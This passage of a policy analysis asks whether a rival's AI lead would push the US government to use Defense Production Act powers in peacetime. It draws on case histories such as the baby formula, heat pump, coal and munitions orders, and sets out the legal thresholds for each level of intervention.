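Narayanan and Kapoor supply the AI-specific part of the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, although they draw no conclusion about mobilization. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from getting people and firms to adopt those products. Invention can advance suddenly, but adoption can't because organizations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get much productivity out of electricity, since owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call sudden economic effects from AI "implausible" and expect the largest ones to take decades.

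In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still argue that human and organizational change sets the pace. But they now give more weight to AI itself, which they expect to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

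Neither essay discusses production powers, and the 2025 one explicitly leaves out military AI, so the attack view requires a further inference. The inference is that if AI changes the world through thousands of slow decisions to adopt it, the country won't suddenly fall behind. Officials would see a series of test results, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and would disagree about what they mean for a war. Nothing would happen that could unite the public behind level 4, let alone level 6. This is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but weaker for weapons, because an army can adopt a new system by order and may need only one AI-designed missile to work.

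Other writers also expect no single decisive moment. Erin Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, thinks AGI will probably enter world politics the way other "non-kinetic" technologies (those that don't work by physical force) have. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that AI could threaten global stability, but they tied the danger to a gradual build-up of abilities rather than to one milestone. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that we can infer anything about later effects from this. That seems right, because a slow start is poor evidence of when AI will begin to run factories.

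### Buildups nobody was attacked for

One objection is that the U.S. government has launched enormous programs without an attack, such as Apollo. The closest military example is the buildup under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Between 1978 and 1987, military purchases rose by about two-thirds after inflation, although the United States fought no major war. Their share of national output rose by 1.7 percentage points, an increase roughly twice Apollo's share at its peak.

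Defenders of the attack view can reply that Washington bought all of this. It seized no factories and rationed no steel for the buildup, and Reagan lifted the remaining price controls on oil a week after taking office. A frightened government at peace spent more money, as the attack view predicts. But this reply is much less convincing for a fast buildup. The earlier buildup took nine years, and if officials thought an AI lead would last 18 months, they couldn't wait for higher prices to get new chip plants built.

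### Could a demonstration do the work of an attack?

The other serious objection is that one spectacular demonstration might frighten people as much as an attack would. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the atomic bomb was a good milestone because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and its effects were immediate. They think AGI has neither property. People already disagreed about whether OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was AGI, and no test could settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that leads don't last, because hundreds of thousands of specialists know how to build these systems and most of them work for private companies.

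This view has had one partial test. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many analysts by releasing a model close to the best American ones. The chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, and policymakers in Washington argued about export controls, but the government didn't ration chips or take over any data centers. The test was only partial because DeepSeek had shown that a rival was catching up at making chatbots, not that it had a weapon.

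A secret demonstration would convince the president and a few committee chairs, but the companies being asked to give up their chips wouldn't have seen it. Officials could publicize or exaggerate it. The Independent Institute's summary of Higgs's research on military spending reports that public opinion in one year is the best single predictor of military spending in the next, and that officials control much of the information behind that opinion. Officials can therefore persuade the public to support a larger budget, but it's less clear that they can persuade a cloud company not to sue.

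The reply fails if the demonstration involves hardware. Suppose China shot down a dozen of its own test missiles with AI-designed interceptors, and American satellites recorded it. That would be as visible as a bomb test, and generals would see at once what it meant for their own missiles. Even *AGI is not a milestone* allows that self-improving AI systems could cause some sudden effects. The attack view would then depend entirely on the claim that seeing a danger is different from being hurt by it. The history supports that claim fairly well for levels 5 and 6. For level 4 the claim is a guess, since the DPA already provides the power and a president could use it before opponents had organized.

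### What would refute the attack view

An order would clearly refute the attack view if it reserved a large share of the country's advanced chips or electricity for a military buildup, over the owners' objections, because of a lead in AI and before any armed attack by the rival. A plant seizure or a wage freeze for the same purpose would refute it more decisively. A DX rating on AI chips wouldn't count, however disruptive, because level 2 action without an attack is compatible with the attack view. An unfulfilled threat or another order covering a minor material wouldn't count either. To count, a chip order would also have to cover things the war with Iran didn't require, such as computing power for training AI models.

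## The view that the powers would be used in small and routine ways

The federal government issues priority ratings all the time, so a DX rating on AI chips would not count against the attack view. The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, according to a summary on Marine Corps University's website, and almost none of them make the news. On the routine view, levels 1 to 3 all work this way now. A president can send out a survey, rate an order or subsidize a factory without a war or a military purpose, so an AI buildout would draw on all three with little publicity.

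On this view, the Commerce Department might begin by asking makers of transformers and gas turbines how long their backlogs are. The Pentagon would put priority ratings on its orders for servers, and the Energy Department would pay part of the cost of a power line. The government has already done all of this in other industries. According to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (2025), Commerce has carried out more than 75 studies of industrial capacity since 1986. In 2011 the Obama administration used the DPA to get information from telecom companies about their networks, including the foreign-made hardware and software on them (level 1). In 2023 the Defense Department gave three companies about $96 million to make printed circuit boards and related electronics (level 3).

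### Critics and supporters of the habit

Grabow, of the Cato Institute, calls the DPA a general-purpose economic tool and objects to the widening definition of national defense. The R Street Institute's *Low Energy Fridays*, another free-market critique, argues that the limits on Title III subsidies are weak because a president can waive them by deeming it necessary to avoid a shortfall. If these critics are right, a president who can call heat pumps essential to national defense can easily do the same for AI chips.

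Some supporters like the act's breadth. Todd Tucker (2024), of the Roosevelt Institute, told a House subcommittee that the act exists to keep both the military and the civilian economy healthy. Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser who wrote the Hudson report, supports using the DPA in peacetime, but only for projects that "expand domestic capacity that the joint force actually needs" or protect something whose loss would hurt the military. A plant for AI-designed interceptors would easily qualify, but a data center that rents computing to banks probably wouldn't unless the Pentagon had a firm claim on part of it.

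Schadlow also thinks the government uses the wrong tools. Agencies mostly give grants, although Title III allows loan guarantees and purchase commitments. In a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a plant's output so that the owner can raise money to build it. From 2018 to 2024, agencies made 222 Title III investments worth about $3.2 billion, an average of roughly $14 million. In her Hudson Institute report, Schadlow found little evidence on whether the money had strengthened any industry as a whole.

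*Defense Production Act 1950-2020*, a paper on the Army War College's website, argues that the act's wider scope has weakened it as a tool for preparing the country for war. If so, small-scale use may not be good practice for something bigger. Schadlow provides some support for this, reporting that agencies outside the Pentagon have struggled with rated contracts, often because their staff didn't understand how a rating passes from a contractor to its suppliers. An AI buildout would need many rated orders for electrical equipment, and the Energy Department has much less experience with such orders than the Pentagon does.

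### Ventilators and baby formula

In March 2020 President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid, and two weeks later he told his health secretary to use the DPA to make General Motors build ventilators. The government signed a rated contract (level 2) for 30,000 ventilators, for about $489 million in total, and GM finished them around the start of September. GM had already begun preparing with Ventec, a ventilator maker, so it's hard to know how much the order added. The Federal Emergency Management Agency also used level 4 allocation powers to keep scarce protective equipment from leaving the country. But Americans were already dying of the virus, so 2020 is poor evidence of what a government does when nobody has been hurt yet.

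The baby formula shortage of 2022 is better evidence. The Covid emergency was still formally in force, but this shortage had another cause. In February, Abbott recalled formula made at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, and closed the plant after several babies who had consumed its products got bacterial infections. The plant had made about a fifth of the country's formula. By May many parents faced empty shelves, and on May 18 President Biden invoked the DPA.

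He used level 2 to let the formula companies, rather than the government, place priority orders, which suppliers had to fill before those of other customers. Nobody claimed that the orders were for soldiers. The first two authorizations gave Abbott priority for ingredients such as sugar and corn syrup, and gave its competitor Reckitt priority for filters and other disposable items for making certain oils used in formula.

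*Economic Security Is National Security*, an essay in the journal *American Affairs*, credits the DPA with helping to resolve the shortage. The DPA may have helped a little, since Reckitt was running its plants at full capacity and a missing filter can stop a production line. But priority for corn syrup couldn't reopen Abbott's Sturgis plant, which had closed over contamination. Abbott needed an agreement with the Food and Drug Administration to do that. It restarted the plant on June 4, had to stop less than two weeks later because of a flood, and restarted it again in July.

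Meanwhile, the FDA relaxed its import rules, and the government flew in tens of millions of bottles' worth of foreign formula. The imports and the reopened plant added to the supply directly, whereas the ratings only helped working factories get their inputs sooner. There doesn't seem to be a public estimate of how much extra formula the ratings led to, but it probably wasn't much.

### Heat pumps

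On June 6, 2022, less than three weeks after the formula order, Biden signed five more determinations under the DPA. They covered solar panels, transformers and other grid equipment, insulation, heat pumps, and a group of hydrogen technologies. A heat pump warms a building by moving heat in from outside, and runs on electricity instead of gas or oil. The Energy Department argued that the determinations would lower families' energy costs and strengthen national security. A senior Pentagon official backed them, saying that using less oil and gas was critical to security.

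The determinations came without money. Congress provided $500 million for DPA projects in the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, and the Energy Department set aside its half for heat pumps. In November 2023, the department picked nine projects at 15 sites to share $169 million. Biden's national climate adviser, Ali Zaidi, called the awards a use of the president's wartime emergency powers. Americans bought about 3.6 million heat pumps that year, so the awards equaled about $47 per heat pump.

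Most of the money was for equipping or enlarging factories, which takes years. Mitsubishi Electric, with a $50 million award, planned to spend about $143 million converting a plant in Maysville, Kentucky, to make compressors starting in 2027. In March 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's findings that green energy goods were essential to national defense, and the White House called them an abuse of the DPA. The rescission didn't automatically cancel existing contracts, but it removed the basis for new ones.

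The policy was meant to build up a domestic industry, but it lasted less than three years. A maker of gas turbines or chip equipment that got a similar offer for an AI buildout would have to wonder whether the next president would continue it. Level 3 money is therefore worth less to a company when presidents use it for their own parties' favored industries.

### Minerals, coal and gas

The second Trump administration continued to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), but for different industries. In March 2025, Trump gave the government's Development Finance Corporation authority under the act to support American mining. In July, the Pentagon used Title III to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the country's main rare-earth mine. Missiles and fighter jets depend on magnets made with rare earths. China, which processes most of the world's supply, had restricted exports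 in April.

As part of the deal, the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. It also promised that all the magnets from a planned factory would find buyers for ten years after the factory opened. This is the most serious level 3 use since the pandemic, because it addresses a real military bottleneck and makes the kind of long-term commitment Schadlow recommends. But it concerns one company, and the magnet factory isn't due to start up until 2028.

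The US government has since bought stakes in many other companies. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation*, puts the number at 35 and argues that no law explicitly authorizes the deals. Smitson (2026), in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, likens the Pentagon's stake in a tungsten company to a "golden share", a share that gives a government special control over certain decisions. A government that can influence a company by buying shares has less reason to send it orders, which somewhat supports the view that the powers would be used in small and routine ways.

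In April 2026 Trump signed five energy determinations, covering coal, large energy infrastructure, grid equipment, petroleum and natural gas, according to Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action*. Columbia Law School's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* reports that all five waived the usual requirements for Title III projects. The determinations made companies eligible for money without requiring them to do anything, as Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* explains.

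The five determinations relied on the national energy emergency that Trump had declared on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), which covers coal, repeats his finding that American energy supply was inadequate and left the country vulnerable to hostile foreign powers. An emergency was formally in force, as in 2020, but this one had lasted 15 months in the world's largest oil-producing country. An emergency declaration by itself is therefore now weak evidence that a government is doing anything drastic.

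The money came from the $1 billion for DPA projects in the July 2025 budget law. Congress gave no further instructions in the law, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). By late October 2026, the Energy Department had announced plans for up to $742 million of the $1 billion. It announced the coal projects first, in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity* (June 2026). Three more announcements followed within a week in October, including *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) and *Energy Department Advances Constitution Pipeline Project with $42 Million* (2026).

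| Project | Money, at most | Stated aim | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million | Reliable power and a stronger coal industry | About $33 million a plant, when a new one costs billions |
| Export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million | Energy exports to Asian allies | Over 10 million tons of cargo a year; the country exports about 100 million tons of coal |
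| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million | Grid reliability and dependable power for defense | About 290 megawatts of added capacity, in a 48-month project |
| Constitution Pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million | Cheaper gas and electricity in the Northeast | Mainly permits and preparation for a 125-mile pipeline |
| Refineries, not yet chosen in October | $150 million | More fuel and lower prices | "Millions of gallons" a day, when American refineries process about 700 million |

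The power-line project is the closest to what an AI buildout would need. Its name includes "Large Load Growth", and "large load" is the electricity industry's term for customers such as data centers and big factories. The department expects to add the project's 290 megawatts of capacity one to four years faster than ordinary upgrades would, but that is only about 4 percent of the 7.4 gigawatts that Berg and Ho estimated for a national AI project. Boudreau (2026), in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, reported that the department turned to the DPA as a Biden-era infrastructure grant ran out, so the act partly replaced ordinary spending.

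The pipeline award has even less to do with mobilization. The pipeline company Williams canceled the project in 2020 after years of legal fights and revived it in 2025 with Trump's support. New York State regulators still opposed it in January 2026. Betz (2026) reports in *Trump administration commits up to $42M to revive stalled Northeast natural gas* that the developers want it running by 2028. Oil & Gas Watch, an environmental news site, questions in *Proposed 125-mile Constitution Pipeline to receive $42 million in taxpayer funding* (2026) why Williams needs public money in a year of record earnings.

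Politics probably explains some of the choices. Roll Call reported that officials announced the pipeline money alongside a Republican congressman in a close race, two weeks before the midterm elections. Vice President JD Vance announced help for a Texas refinery while campaigning for a Republican Senate candidate. These announcements fit Grabow's account much better than Schadlow's.

### Munitions and oil after the Iran war

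The war with Iran gave the administration a military reason to use the DPA. Trump's June 11 memorandum found a possible direct threat to national defense, but it authorized the Pentagon only to seek voluntary agreements with industry, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). It didn't ration anything or order any company to make missiles. Voluntary agreements fall below level 1, since even a survey compels a company to answer.

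*Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge of the Pentagon's industrial policy, as wanting suppliers to be able to "essentially collude" on production problems without breaking antitrust law. Rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems were among the worst bottlenecks. Cadenazzi had been pushing for the agreements for nine months, since well before the war began. The Pentagon was also providing $1 billion for a rocket-motor business and had made deals in which missile makers agreed to invest in their own plants.

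This counts against the emergency view. The government had a real shortage caused by fighting, in an industry whose main customer is the government, yet it still preferred contracts and cooperation to compulsion at levels 4 and 5. With an AI lead, the shortage would be less obvious and the companies would have many other customers. Still, missile makers were already working under rated orders, so the government didn't need to announce anything new to keep using level 2.

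On October 22 Trump signed a separate memorandum on petroleum. Crude oil and diesel prices had surged since the war began in late February, and he wrote that tight financing, slow permits and supply problems would otherwise keep the country from getting enough energy in time. The memo allowed financial support for oil production, refining, pipelines and storage (level 3) but named no projects, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026). It gave this authority to the secretary of war, as EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reported. The April determination had given the same kind of authority to the energy secretary.

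### How low the bar is

Invoking the DPA is easy. Biden invoked it for infant formula and then for clean energy within three weeks, and Trump signed five determinations in a day. But almost nobody in these cases had to give up anything valuable. Most of the companies involved received money, and the suppliers that had to serve formula makers first presumably still sold everything they had, only in a different order. Presidents' readiness to use the DPA to give a company $40 million is therefore weak evidence that they would use it to take chips worth that much from one.

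The sums are also small compared with what forecasters imagine for AI. The Energy Department's $742 million is about 0.3 percent of the $244 billion a year that Epoch AI's hypothetical national project would cost. Title III can support much larger efforts. During and after the Korean War, the government used the DPA to expand heavy industry, and American aluminum production more than doubled, from 720,000 tons in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954, according to the Hudson Institute. None of the uses since 2022 has come close to doubling an industry's output.

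The peacetime uses may have been small only because the problems were small. Formula makers needed filters, so the government helped them get some. If the Pentagon needed half of the country's AI chips, it could issue rated orders for them under the same rules. Level 2 has been used for something big and urgent before. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved a DX rating for a new type of armored truck, which put it first in line for steel and parts. But roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq at the time. The peacetime cases don't show whether a president would do something that disruptive because of an AI lead.

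The slow pace of level 3 subsidies is a problem for the routine view. The heat-pump awards came 17 months after Biden's determination, and the coal awards came 11 months after Congress provided the money. In a fiscal year 2025 snapshot in Schadlow's report, agencies had committed only about 18 percent of $2 billion in DPA funds. Subsidies at this pace would mostly arrive too late to exploit a short AI lead, so officials would have to choose between paying much more through ordinary contracts and moving to higher levels.

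The Trump administration has also used the DPA for more than subsidies. Early in 2026, it used the act to override state regulators and restart an oil and gas operation. *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*, by Joel Dodge and Todd Tucker, examines the case in the same Vanderbilt University series as Tirumala (2026). The loser in that case, however, was a state government and not a company with other customers to serve.

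Its orders to coal plants are harder to fit into the routine view. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Energy Department has used authority meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. In May 2025, about a week before a Michigan utility planned to close its Campbell plant, the department ordered the utility to keep it running, and then kept renewing the order. The authority comes from the Federal Power Act, not the DPA. In form this is level 5, because the government made owners produce something they had decided to stop producing.

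So the government does issue compulsory orders in peacetime, which also counts against a strict version of the attack view. But these orders were not part of a military buildup, and each applied to a single plant in an industry that regulators already control closely. The Michigan utility could also seek to recover its losses from electricity customers across the region, whereas a cloud company whose chips went to the Pentagon under a rated order would have no such customers to charge.

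## What the law requires before each power can be used

The Energy Department kept Michigan's Campbell coal plant open in peacetime under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order a plant to run after deciding that an emergency exists. The statute lists "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" as one possible cause of an emergency, and AI data centers are causing such increases on some regional grids. Many production powers similarly require an official to make a written finding but give that official wide discretion.

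A national emergency declaration is more formal, but it isn't hard to make. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out the procedure without defining an emergency. The president signs a declaration, names the statutes he intends to use and notifies Congress. The declaration lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto that resolution, so in practice ending it takes two-thirds of each house. Dozens of declared emergencies are usually in force at once. President Biden declared one in August 2023 over China's progress in advanced chips, quantum computing and AI, and used it to restrict American investment there. A president who wanted to call a rival's AI lead an emergency would have a precedent, although Biden's declaration led to no orders to factories.

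A declaration loosens the main legal test for wartime production powers at only one of the six levels.

| Level | Main authority | Required finding or condition | Is a declared emergency needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | DPA section 705 | The information is needed to run the act | No |
| 2. Priority ratings | DPA section 101(a) | The work promotes "the national defense" | No |
| 3. Public money | DPA section 303 | The president signs three findings; Congress must approve totals above $50 million | No, but it waives these conditions |
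| 4. Allocation | DPA section 101(a) and (b) | As for level 2, plus scarcity and hardship if the order controls a civilian market | No |
| 5. Compulsory orders and seizure | Selective Service Act, section 18; Title 10, section 4882 | The armed forces need the goods promptly, or war "is imminent" | No |
| 6. Prices, wages and labor | No general standing power | Congress passes a new law | A declaration wouldn't be enough |

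### Information and voluntary agreements

Section 705 authorizes level 1 demands. It applies to "any person", and the Congressional Research Service quotes its test as whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. The agency must first define the scope of its inquiry and check that no other agency already has adequate data. It can then demand survey answers, records and sworn testimony. The main limit is that the inquiry has to serve the DPA. Asking chipmakers whether they could fill a military order clearly meets that requirement, but asking an AI company about its politics wouldn't.

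Voluntary agreements under section 708 fall below level 1, but their legal test sounds more alarming. The president or a delegate must find conditions that may pose "a direct threat" to national defense or its preparedness programs. President Trump made that finding for munitions in June 2026, Reuters reported. The test is strict because the agreements come with antitrust protection, and the attorney general must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do. A "direct threat" finding may therefore mean only that some companies, such as rocket-motor makers, want to meet under that protection.

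### Priority ratings and the meaning of "national defense"

Under section 101(a), as FindLaw reproduces it, the president may give contracts priority over others if he considers them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He may also require anyone he finds capable of performing these contracts to accept them. The section does not mention war or emergency.

Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued in 2012, lets three officials approve programs, so the president doesn't sign each order. The defense secretary approves military programs, the energy secretary approves energy programs, and the homeland security secretary approves most of the rest. The executive order directs agencies to prepare to use the powers "under both emergency and non-emergency conditions". DX ratings need a decision by the defense secretary or the deputy secretary.

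Almost everything at level 2 therefore depends on what counts as national defense. The 1950 act dealt mainly with the armed forces, atomic energy and military aid to allies. Congress has widened it repeatedly:

- In 1975 it added section 101(c), which lets the president prioritize or allocate equipment and materials in order to "maximize domestic energy supplies", in the words of the text on govinfo, the Government Publishing Office's website.
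- In 1980 it designated energy as a "strategic and critical material", as the copy on Justia shows.
- In 1994 it added emergency preparedness, which brought in natural disasters.
- In 2003 it added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.
- In 2009 it added homeland security and help for other countries' critical infrastructure, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

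Grabow is right that the definition keeps growing. But Congress voted for each of these changes, so presidents didn't simply stretch an old wartime law. One odd result, which Farber (2026) points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, is that the act still favors renewable energy, a year and a half after the White House called Biden's green-energy findings an abuse of the act.

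The definition doesn't mention AI, but a president could fit an AI buildout into it. AI-designed weapons are military production, and a gas turbine for a data center is energy production. The data center itself might be critical infrastructure, which the act defines as physical or "cyber-based" systems whose loss would badly damage national security, including economic security. That claim would be reasonable for the site that trains the country's best military model but weak for one that mostly makes advertisements.

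The 1980 change called energy strategic but gave the president no new authority to allocate fuel or electricity. The president can still use section 101(a), as the government did in January 2001 to make natural gas suppliers keep serving a California utility close to bankruptcy. But a president who wanted to divert electricity from homes and factories to a data center would have a stronger legal basis under the Federal Power Act.

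### Money for factories

Section 303, the DPA's main power to subsidize production, normally requires the president's personal signature. The president must find that the item is essential to national defense, that industry won't supply it in time, and that the chosen form of support is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

The law also requires an act of Congress when total spending on one shortfall exceeds $50 million, so an agency can't avoid the requirement by splitting a $200 million plant into four contracts. The rule for loan guarantees is milder, requiring the president to notify two committees in writing and wait 30 days when the total exceeds $50 million (U.S. Code, 2023).

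The president can avoid most of these requirements. Section 303, as published on FindLaw, allows him to waive them, including the three findings, "during a period of national emergency declared by the Congress or the President". The text doesn't require the emergency to be related to the shortfall, so a president could pay for a missile plant during an unrelated emergency, although a court might infer that a connection is needed. Some emergency is always in force, so the waiver is always available. Without relying on an emergency, he can also waive the requirements by finding that he must act to prevent a shortfall that would severely impair national defense.

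So appropriations are the stronger limit at level 3. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion that Congress has provided for DPA work since fiscal year 2020, mostly for the pandemic. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes about $30.4 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for missile and munitions production. If Congress approved anything close to this, the government would have more than twice as much for level 3 in one year as it had in the previous seven. Small subsidies would then no longer be typical of level 3, even though the government had not used any emergency power.

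### Rationing and the civilian market

Section 101(a) also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities". Before he uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, section 101(b) requires him to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that meeting defense needs any other way would disrupt normal distribution enough "to create appreciable hardship".

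The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market. The narrower reading is also more practical, because otherwise the president would have to declare a shortage before the Pentagon could give an order for boots a priority rating.

The hardship finding protects civilians more from disorder than from losing supplies. If the Pentagon keeps placing DX orders for AI chips, the remaining buyers will bid against each other for what is left, and hedge funds may outbid hospitals. The president could then argue that planned rationing would do less damage, so heavy use of level 2 can create the legal case for level 4.

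The Commerce Department's rules are stricter than the statute. They allow allocation only when priority ratings can't meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. They also prohibit rationing at the retail level. An administration could change these rules without going to Congress.

### Compulsory orders and plant seizure

Two statutes outside the DPA still allow level 5 action.

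The president can use section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 (now 50 U.S.C. 3816) without a war or an emergency. He must first determine that prompt delivery of certain goods is in the interest of national security. He can then order them from anyone whose plant or mine can produce them, and the owner must give the order priority. If the owner refuses, the president may take over the plant and run it, with fair compensation, and the owner can also face up to three years in prison.

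The main restriction is that the president can order only goods whose purchase Congress has already authorized "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or for the old Atomic Energy Commission, according to the govinfo text. A missile interceptor qualifies, but a data center with civilian customers probably doesn't. For an order above $25 million, the president must also notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. The statute lets either house block the order during that time, but the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of that kind in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so only the delay is likely to be enforceable.

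The other statute, section 4882 of Title 10 (section 2538 before a recent renumbering), applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". It covers goods that a company is capable of producing, even if it doesn't make them now, and lets the government seize a plant that could readily be converted to make arms. It has no waiting period and isn't limited to purchases that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. The president decides whether war is imminent, and judges would be reluctant to contradict him. But an AI lead alone wouldn't make war imminent in any ordinary sense, so he would need to point to troop movements or something similar.

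These statutes are evidence both for and against the attack view. Neither requires an enemy attack, and section 18 doesn't even require a crisis. But Congress let the president use the broader power only when war is approaching, which suggests that its members also thought an ordinary danger shouldn't be enough.

### Where the Supreme Court has stopped presidents

When President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, he had a stronger factual case than a peacetime AI lead would give a later president. American soldiers were fighting in Korea, and the country had been under a declared national emergency since December 1950. His lawyers conceded that he hadn't met the conditions of the existing seizure statutes, and relied instead on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief.

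In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president needed authority from a statute or the Constitution and had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents power to seize plants in labor disputes and decided not to.

Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. A DX rating on drone chips belongs in the first category. Seizing a data center to stop a rival from catching up, without meeting the terms of section 18 or Title 10, would probably belong in the last, because Congress has specified when presidents may seize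 plants.

In February 2026 the Court limited emergency economic powers again, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law for dealing with foreign threats. The Court held, again by six to three, that the power to "regulate" imports under that law doesn't include tariffs. It didn't need to decide whether the emergencies were real. Three justices in the majority wanted clearer authorization from Congress before a president could use a power with such large economic effects. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to rule out the tariffs.

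Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) expressly gives the president power to prioritize and allocate, so *Learning Resources* is less of an obstacle to using those powers than to reading them creatively, such as using "allocate services" to take over the management of an AI company. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 isn't much of a substitute for the DPA, since it reaches only property and transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

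### What Congress would have to pass for level 6

Under Section 104, the DPA does not authorize wage or price controls unless Congress has first approved them by joint resolution. President Nixon's 1971 freeze relied on a separate law, the Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, which expired in 1974. Congress would have to pass a similar law that covers both wages and prices, sets penalties, and creates an agency to enforce the controls.

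Labor controls would require new legislation. Title I excludes employment contracts. Most young men still have to register for the draft, but the president can't call them up as soldiers unless Congress restores that power. Directing civilians to work in chip plants would require a separate law. Level 6 is the only level at which the law supports the claim that an alarmed president couldn't act alone.

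### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA's powers lapsed on September 30, 2025. In November, Congress revived them until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and then extended them to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, would extend them further, to December 11. The House cleared the bill on September 1, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026).

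On December 5, 2026, the act therefore had six days left. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds expected one lasting until February or March, and the White House had reportedly suggested March 31. Recent stopgaps have extended the DPA, so the next one probably will too, but Congress has to include the extension.

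A lapse in the Defense Production Act only partly suspends it. Ramish, Prince and Amorosi (2025), in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, advised contractors during the 2025 gap that existing rated contracts remained in force and that suppliers kept their protection from lawsuits. Agencies couldn't award new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, though they could arguably place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. Section 708, which covers voluntary agreements, and section 104, which bans price and wage controls, don't expire.

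That advice concerned only the DPA, and the government has a fallback for military goods. The act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742, which let agencies rate military orders under the Selective Service Act and related statutes. The Federal Acquisition Regulation still lists that order as a basis for ratings. If the DPA lapsed during an AI scare, the Pentagon could probably keep rating orders for missiles, but it would have much more trouble rating an order for a commercial data center's transformer.

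The stopgap also limits a military buildout more directly. As printed in the Congressional Record (2026), it bars the Pentagon from using the stopgap's money to start producing items that Congress hadn't previously funded, or to raise production rates above the 2026 level. It also bars most new projects. An AI-designed interceptor would be a new item, so without an exception or money from another law, the Pentagon couldn't start buying it, even if it gave the contract the highest priority rating.

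### A bill that would require an emergency

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) would renew the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031 and make it somewhat harder to use. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as allowing the use of Title I only in response to a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. If that reading is right, ordinary level 2 ratings would require such an emergency for the first time, and the Pentagon would need one to rate the hundreds of thousands of orders it rates each year.

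The bill's wording supports a narrower reading. It puts the new condition in section 101(b), which governs control of the civilian market, so the condition would restrict level 4 orders of that kind but not routine ratings. The bill would also limit such controls to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the president reports to Congress that it is essential. It removes "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to consider any order under that section necessary.

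At level 3, the bill would remove the emergency waiver but raise the threshold from $50 million to $100 million. Above that amount, agencies would have to notify Congress instead of getting its approval. Agencies would also make the findings instead of the president. Large subsidies might become easier to arrange, even though officials could no longer skip the findings. The bill would also set up a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how AI and other fields affect national defense.

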